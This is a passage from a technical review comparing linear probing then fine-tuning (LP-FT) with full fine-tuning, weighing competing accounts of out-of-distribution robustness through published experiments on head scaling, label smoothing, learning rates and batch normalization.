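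Some recent studies find that full fine-tuning trades OOD accuracy for ID accuracy, but *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) found that OOD accuracy closely tracked ID accuracy. The study fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million labelled images, training on one DomainNet style at a time, testing on the others, and following accuracy throughout training. It compared seven methods, including linear probing and full fine-tuning but not LP-FT. Where OOD accuracy tracks ID accuracy in this way, LP-FT has no loss of robustness to prevent.

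Outside vision, *RoFt-Mol* (2025) compared fine-tuning methods for networks that predict the properties of molecules. One of these was surgical fine-tuning, which trains only selected layers. LP-FT's average score was slightly higher than surgical fine-tuning's in one set of results (78.6 against 78.3) and lower in another (77.7 against 79.5). For language models, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared LP-FT with full fine-tuning on shifted data. The best evidence for these models is still Tomihari and Sato's experiment with RoBERTa, a model from 2019, where LP-FT's average gain was under a point.

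### Can anyone check the conditions in advance?

Defenders of the distortion account can reply that it predicts a benefit only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Some of the exceptions don't meet these conditions. For example, CIFAR-10.1 is a very small shift, and the large feature change on CIFAR-10 suggests that the pretrained features needed improvement.

The reply is less convincing for *Lipsum-FT*. Going from photographs to sketches is a large shift, and the text head's accuracy shows that the frozen features can support good predictions on sketches. But Kumar and colleagues' theory also requires the training data to cover the features well enough for probing to find the right head, and the probe's much lower accuracy on the same features suggests that this condition failed. The theory also predicts that any well-aligned head should protect the features, and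 fine-tuning from the text head gave the best OOD accuracy in all six cases. The zero head's results are harder to explain, because it counts as badly aligned under the theory but still beat the probed head every time.

Kumar and colleagues' proof that LP-FT helps assumes perfect features, as does the proof in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, so none of this contradicts either theorem.

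A practitioner can't measure the theory's conditions directly. Feature quality is defined as the distance to an ideal backbone that no one has, and the size of the shift depends on data that may not exist yet. An obvious substitute for feature quality is how close linear probing comes to full fine-tuning on held-out ID data, but the published results show that this can mislead:

| Experiment | LP minus FT, ID | LP minus FT, OOD | LP-FT minus FT, OOD |
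|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL (Kumar) | −5.5 | +2.7 | +8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 (Kumar) | −5.5 | −9.6 | +1.2 |
| FMoW (Kumar) | −7.4 | +4.6 | +4.8 |
| DomainNet, ViT-B/16 (*Lipsum-FT*, zero head) | −1.7 | −5.5 | −7.0 |

The linear probe trailed full fine-tuning on ID data by the smallest margin in the one experiment where LP-FT did harm, and by the largest margin on FMoW, where LP-FT helped.

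A small labelled sample of shifted data would be more useful, since one could check whether linear probing beats full fine-tuning on it. But this check would have given the wrong answer for CIFAR-10.1, where linear probing did much worse than full fine-tuning but LP-FT did better. Anyone with such a sample could test LP-FT on it directly.

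## Which ingredient does the work? Experiments that change one at a time

Testing LP-FT on shifted data shows whether it helps on a given task, but not why, because LP-FT changes several things at once. A probed head is more accurate than a random one, usually larger in norm and more confident, and already relies on some features more than others. The fine-tuning stage also tends to use a lower learning rate than ordinary full fine-tuning. Researchers have tried to vary these ingredients separately, but few experiments changed only one, and even fewer measured OOD accuracy.

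### Rescaling the head

Tomihari and Sato multiplied the head's weights by factors from 0.1 to 100 just before full fine-tuning, then measured how far the features moved. They tested both random and probed heads on CB, RTE and the Amazon reviews. On SST-5, one of the OOD sets, larger factors almost always led to smaller feature changes for both kinds of head.

Enlarging the head doesn't isolate the effect of its size, because it also lowers the starting error on examples the head classifies correctly and raises it on the others. If the head classifies nearly all the training examples correctly, the average starting error falls, so the head-norm and starting-error accounts both predict less feature change.

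The random heads are more informative. The Amazon task has three categories, and a small random head gives each a probability of about a third, which leaves an error of length 0.82. Enlarging the head enough makes it give nearly all the probability to one category, which is correct only about a third of the time, so the average error rises to about 0.94. The features moved less with the larger random head, even though its starting error was slightly higher. This is good evidence that a larger head can reduce feature change without reducing the starting error.

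The effect may depend on the optimizer, however. Tomihari and Sato used Adam, which compensates for differences in gradient size. Under plain gradient descent, a larger head also produces larger gradients in the backbone, which could offset the effect.

At large head sizes, the features also moved less when training started from a probed head than from a random one, which suggests that head size isn't all that matters. CB may be an exception, which Tomihari and Sato attribute to its small training set. But their settings for the Amazon reviews list a learning rate of 0.00001 for full fine-tuning and 0.000001 for LP-FT. If the rescaled runs kept those rates, LP-FT's lower rate could explain much of the difference.

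They didn't report accuracy for the rescaled heads, so the experiment doesn't show whether head size affects robustness. That matters because, on the same reviews, LP-FT had moved the features far less than full fine-tuning did but gained less than a point of OOD accuracy.

### Changing the size but not the confidence

A cleaner control follows from the feature update equation, though the derivation is my own and not Tomihari and Sato's. The control multiplies the head's weights and constants by a number α, then divides the scores by α before softmax turns them into probabilities. The two changes cancel, so the network starts with the same predictions, confidence and error, relies on the same features, and differs only in having larger stored weights.

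Write V for the original head and U = αV for the stored one. The scores are Uh(x)/α, which equals Vh(x). Under plain gradient descent, the first step then works as follows:

1. The scores still depend on the features through V, and the errors are the same. The first update to the features is therefore unchanged.
2. The scores depend on the stored weights through h(x)/α, so the gradient for U is 1/α times the gradient for V in the original network. The step changes U by 1/α times as much.
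3. The head's effect on the scores is U/α, so the effective head changes by 1/α² times as much as it would have.

With α = 10, the effective head learns a hundred times more slowly, and nothing else about the first step changes. The kernel goes from Θ = P + F to P/α² + F, so the backbone's share grows just as it would if the head were α times larger, but the predictions don't become more confident. With Adam, the stored weights move about equally far for any α, so the effective head slows by a factor of α instead of α².

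The earlier example with two inputs and one feature shows what happens over a full training run. (The correct prediction for its OOD input, (0, 1), is 1.) Suppose the effective head starts at 1, as it might after a short probe, so the first prediction for the training input is 0.71 for every α. The quantity that stays constant during training is now α²v² − b₁² − b₂², which gives these results:

| α | Learning speed of the effective head | Distance the training feature moves | Final prediction for (0, 1) |
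|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 times faster | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | Unchanged | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 100 times slower | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The larger stored head makes the feature move further. The first update to the feature is the same in every row, but when α is 10, the head hardly learns, so the backbone corrects nearly all the remaining error. When α is 0.1, the head corrects the error before the feature has moved much.

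This makes the head-norm account more precise. A large head can reduce how far the features move because each unit of movement changes the scores more, and the size of that change depends on the effective weights, V. Scaling V up necessarily makes the network more confident. If confidence is held fixed, scaling changes only how fast the head learns, and in this example a head that learns slowly does harm.

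A small α amounts to training the head faster than the backbone. Under plain gradient descent, α = 0.32 corresponds to a head learning rate ten times the backbone's, and α = 0.03 to roughly the thousandfold ratio that Boursier and Flammarion used in their two-timescale method. One could run this control on a real network by starting from the same probed head with several values of α and comparing OOD accuracy.

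### Making the probe less confident

Ren and colleagues changed the probe's confidence by smoothing its labels. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct category slightly below 1 and divides the remainder among the other categories. With ten categories and their setting of 0.9, the correct category gets 91% and each of the others gets 1%. A probe that fits these targets perfectly still has an error of length 0.095 when full fine-tuning begins with ordinary labels, however long the probing lasts.

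Ren and colleagues tested this on STL images, using ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet either with labels or with SimCLR. The backbone pretrained with labels gives the cleaner comparison because its probe classified every training image correctly with or without label smoothing. Smoothing therefore changed the probe's confidence but not its training accuracy. They also ran two controls, one with smoothed labels in both stages and one with smoothing only in full fine-tuning. The table gives the average squared distance the features moved and the percentage accuracy on held-out STL images.

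| Labels in probing | Labels in full fine-tuning | Squared distance, labelled pretraining | Accuracy | Squared distance, SimCLR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 6.7 | 97.58 | 1.79 | 93.91 |
| Smoothed | Ordinary | 9.3 | 97.92 | 1.84 | 94.30 |
| Smoothed | Smoothed | 7.4 | 97.69 | 1.73 | 94.02 |
| Ordinary | Smoothed | 13.9 | 97.04 | 3.04 | 93.21 |

Smoothing the labels only during probing increased feature change and slightly raised accuracy. When fine-tuning used smoothed labels too, the probe already matched the fine-tuning targets, and most of the effect disappeared. This supports Ren and colleagues' claim that the extra feature change came from the error left after probing, not from smoothing itself.

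When labels were smoothed only during full fine-tuning, the features moved furthest and accuracy fell. The probe's predictions were more confident than the smoothed targets, so training had to reduce that confidence. Ren and colleagues say this moves the features in the opposite direction, and they advise against smoothing more in full fine-tuning than in probing.

That last control is also a problem for the head-norm account. A probe that fits ordinary labels almost perfectly has a starting error of about 0.095 against smoothed targets, the same length as when the labels are reversed. Its head should also be larger, because the loss on ordinary labels keeps falling as the correct category's lead grows, while the loss on smoothed labels is lowest at a lead of about 4.5. If larger heads always reduced feature change, the features should have moved less than 9.3, but they moved 13.9. The feature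 update equation allows this, since a larger head produces a larger feature update for the same error. But neither the size of the head nor the length of the starting error predicts the result alone.

The accuracy gains in this experiment were only about a third of a point. In the probing-length experiments, smoothing the labels of a 200-epoch probe raised test accuracy in eight of the ten combinations of task and pretraining, by as much as 4.2 points on the molecule task Tox21. Smoothing beat the best unsmoothed probing length in only five of the ten combinations, and in none of the three with CIFAR-10 pretraining, where the features were least suitable. On Flowers with those features, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 42.3%.

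All of these tests used ID data. Under a large distribution shift with good pretrained features, the extra feature change could just as easily reduce accuracy.

### Using a head trained on different features

Linear probing trains the head on unchanged pretrained features. In *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Makes a Good Classification Head*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2022) asked whether a head would work better if trained on features already slightly adapted to the task. They first trained the head together with a small number of other weights, using LoRA, BitFit or prefix-tuning. Within the backbone, BitFit trains only the bias terms, while prefix-tuning adds trainable vectors that the model processes along with the text. They then restored the original backbone, kept the trained head and fine-tuned the whole model.

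They compared this with full fine-tuning and LP-FT on nine language tasks, using RoBERTa-large and the same total number of training steps for each method. The first stage took 10% of the steps. The head had two layers, so their linear probing was not strictly linear. Each task's score is the average of four runs, and the metric for most tasks is accuracy.

| Starting head for full fine-tuning | Average score |
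|---|---|
| Random | 86.96 |
| Probed (LP-FT) | 86.74 |
| Trained with prefix-tuning | 87.73 |
| Trained with LoRA | 87.85 |
| Trained with BitFit | 87.86 |

The averages make the improvement look more general than it is. Without the tiny CB test set, where BitFit scored 99.1 against 94.6 for full fine-tuning, its lead falls from 0.9 points to about 0.45. The first stage also performs well on its own. LoRA alone averaged 87.49 and BitFit 87.24, so the second stage added only 0.4 to 0.6 points.

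Still, the probed head gave no improvement here, and Yang and colleagues offer a plausible reason. RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words, and its features may not contain enough information for classification. Linear probing alone averaged only 65.8. If the features do lack that information, even the best head for them is a poor starting point, because the backbone has to change a lot before the network can do the task.

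How far the features moved fits this explanation. On RTE, full fine-tuning moved the training features 42.5 units and LP-FT moved them 36.7. Full fine-tuning with a head from prefix-tuning left the features 27.4 units from those of the prefix-tuned model.

The start of training is harder to reconcile with the starting-error account. Heads from parameter-efficient tuning produced gradients about a hundred times larger than random heads did. With a BitFit head on RTE, the backbone's weights moved away from their pretrained values faster than in ordinary fine-tuning for the first thousand steps, but ended up closer to those values than ordinary fine-tuning left them. A small total change therefore doesn't require a small first update. Having a head that directs the backbone toward a good nearby solution seems to matter more.

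When Yang and colleagues trained the BitFit head for longer in the first stage and kept the second stage fixed, the results barely changed. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, found that probing can go on too long. A possible explanation for Yang and colleagues' result is that a longer first stage doesn't remove the error that full fine-tuning needs, because restoring the backbone brings some of it back.

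Ren and colleagues reset the last block of a ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLR, trained it as part of the head during probing, and then trained the whole network. On DomainNet's quick drawings, this raised the probe's training accuracy from 64% to 98% and the final validation accuracy from 59.7% to 67.0%. Validation accuracy rose from 61.5% to 65.7% on sketches and barely changed on photographs. Resetting the block reduced the error at the start of full fine-tuning and also removed pretrained features that may not have suited drawings, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

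Neither group tested on shifted data. The distortion account predicts that a head from parameter-efficient tuning will improve OOD accuracy only if it is also well aligned with the features of OOD inputs, and ID scores can't show whether it is.

### Learning rates

Kumar and colleagues did use shifted data when they varied the training settings on Living-17. They reasoned that if the harm comes from a head that learns too slowly, a higher learning rate for the head should reduce it, so they trained a randomly initialized head at ten times the backbone's rate. They also tried penalizing changes to the backbone's weights, and side-tuning, which freezes the pretrained network and adds the features of a second, trainable network to those of the frozen one.

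| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FT | 97.1 | 77.8 |
| FT with a penalty on weight changes | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| FT with a tenfold head learning rate | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| Side-tuning | 95.5 | 81.0 |
| LP | 96.5 | 82.2 |
| LP-FT | 97.8 | 82.6 |

Kumar and colleagues closed a little over half of the gap between full fine-tuning and LP-FT by giving the head a learning rate ten times that of the rest of the network. In the two-input example, where the head starts at zero, a tenfold rate raises the OOD prediction from 0.62 to 0.87, which closes two-thirds of the gap to the correct answer of 1. A thousandfold rate raises it to 0.998. Kumar and colleagues tried only the tenfold rate, so a larger ratio might have brought full fine-tuning closer to LP-FT.

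This is the most direct evidence that the order of training matters partly because it lets the head learn before the backbone changes. But it can't distinguish the distortion account from the starting-error account. Ren and colleagues expect the same benefit, because a head that learns quickly reduces the error and settles on a consistent direction before the features have moved far.

The side-tuning result shows that preserving the pretrained features is not enough. Side-tuning kept them unchanged, but its OOD accuracy was slightly below linear probing's, and its ID accuracy was the lowest in the table. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the added network, which started from random weights, couldn't learn good features from about 40,000 training images.

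The other learning-rate question is how much LP-FT gains from the lower rate in its second stage. Kumar and colleagues chose the rate for each method by ID accuracy, and the best rate for LP-FT was usually lower. That is a fair way to compare two recipes, but their measurements of feature change therefore combine the effects of the head and the rate. In their appendix, LP-FT reduced the movement of ID features by a factor of about 9 on FMoW, 30 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on DomainNet.

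Trivedi and colleagues relied even more on low learning rates, and also froze the batch-normalization parameters. A probed head evidently didn't protect the network at ordinary rates. But a random head might learn almost nothing at their lowest rate, 0.0000003, so comparing against full fine-tuning at that rate would be unfair. A better experiment would test probed and random heads over the same range of backbone learning rates, and set the head's rate separately so that a random head could still learn.

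Experiments at equal learning rates give little support to the idea that a probed head alone improves robustness. In *Lipsum-FT*, LP-FT did worse than full fine-tuning on OOD data, and Tomihari and Sato didn't test OOD data in their equal-rate comparisons.

### Batch normalization and the optimizer

Many image networks, including ResNets, contain batch-normalization layers. During training, these layers rescale each internal signal using its mean and spread over the current batch of images, then stretch and shift the result using trainable weights. They also keep running averages of the mean and spread to use in testing.

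Batch normalization layers can change the features even when every gradient is zero. As full fine-tuning begins, their running averages start drifting toward the statistics of the new training data. If the probe was trained on features computed with the old averages, the head may no longer fit the features as soon as the layers switch to batch statistics. The feature update equation leaves out these changes because it covers only gradient descent. Freezing the trainable weights doesn't prevent them unless the running averages are frozen too.

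Researchers who use LP-FT with ResNets have had to deal with this. *On Fine-Tuned Deep Features for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) says that its version of LP-FT needs special treatment of batch normalization. That version also lowers the learning rate from 0.01 in probing to 0.0001 in full fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato report that Ha, Jeong and Lee improved LP-FT in *Domain-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2024) by aligning the batch-normalization layers with the target domain.

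Batch normalization can't be the whole explanation for LP-FT's advantage, because vision transformers such as CLIP's ViT-B/16 don't use it. Kumar and colleagues still found that LP-FT beat full fine-tuning on Living-17's OOD images with that backbone. But batch normalization could account for some of the variation between studies of ResNets, including the five-point difference between two groups' LP-FT results on CIFAR-10.

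The optimizer may also matter. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with AdamW, a version of Adam, using seven pretrained models and five benchmarks with distribution shifts. AdamW often did much better than SGD on vision transformers and on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. The gaps were largest in models where the first layer, which turns pieces of the image into vectors, had unusually large gradients. Freezing that layer during SGD closed 85% of the gap in in-distribution (ID) accuracy, although the layer contains only 0.7% of the weights in a standard vision transformer.

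According to the paper, the large gradients may not be the cause. Even so, the result shows that a small layer at the opposite end of the network from the head can have a large effect on fine-tuning. An explanation based only on the head may therefore be incomplete, and an LP-FT result from one optimizer may not hold with another.

### What each account predicts

Replacing cross-entropy with squared loss would also help to separate the accounts. Squared loss penalises scores that overshoot their targets, so it doesn't keep enlarging the head as cross-entropy does. Kumar and colleagues' theorems use squared loss and show that a good head still protects the features, so in theory the benefit doesn't require this growth. If LP-FT lost its advantage under squared loss in practice, that would support the head-norm account.

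The test would need squared loss in both stages. Suppose a probe with ten categories gives the correct one a score of exactly 1 and the others 0. If full fine-tuning then switched to cross-entropy, softmax would give the correct category a probability of only 23%. The starting error would be 0.81, not much below the 0.95 of an untrained head, so most of the benefit that the starting-error account attributes to probing would be lost.

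The table gives each account's predicted change in OOD accuracy when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Some of these predictions are inferred from an account's logic rather than stated in the papers. The calibration prediction follows Oh and colleagues' claim that better ID calibration improves OOD accuracy. Temperature scaling after training appears only for comparison, since it can't change accuracy.

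| Intervention | Distortion | Starting error | Head norm | Simplicity bias | Calibration | Tested with OOD data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the probed head | Same or lower | Higher if the probe makes few training errors | Higher | Same | Lower if overconfidence grows | Feature change only |
| Raise α, keeping confidence fixed | Same or lower | Same or lower | Higher if the backbone's share of the kernel matters | Unclear | Unclear | Not in the studies above |
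| Use squared loss in both stages | LP-FT keeps its lead | LP-FT keeps its lead | Lead shrinks | LP-FT keeps its lead | Unclear | Not in the studies above |
| Smooth the labels in probing | About the same | Lower | Lower | Unclear | Higher if calibration improves | No, ID only |
| Use a head from parameter-efficient tuning | Higher if better aligned | Lower if the starting error is larger | Depends on its norm | Depends on the features it uses | Unclear | No, ID only |
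| Train a random head ten times faster | Higher | Higher | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes: higher on Living-17 |
| Use equal learning rates for FT and LP-FT | LP-FT leads | LP-FT leads | LP-FT leads | LP-FT leads | Unclear | Yes: LP-FT trailed with CLIP |
| Freeze batch normalization in both methods | LP-FT leads | LP-FT leads | LP-FT leads | LP-FT leads | Unclear | Not as a separate change |
| Modify the probe to avoid shortcuts | Higher only if better aligned | Same if the starting error is equal | Same if the norm is equal | Higher | Unclear | Yes: higher on CIFAR-10, little change elsewhere |
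| Apply temperature scaling after training | Same | Same | Same | Same | Higher if calibration itself is the cause | Yes: accuracy cannot change |
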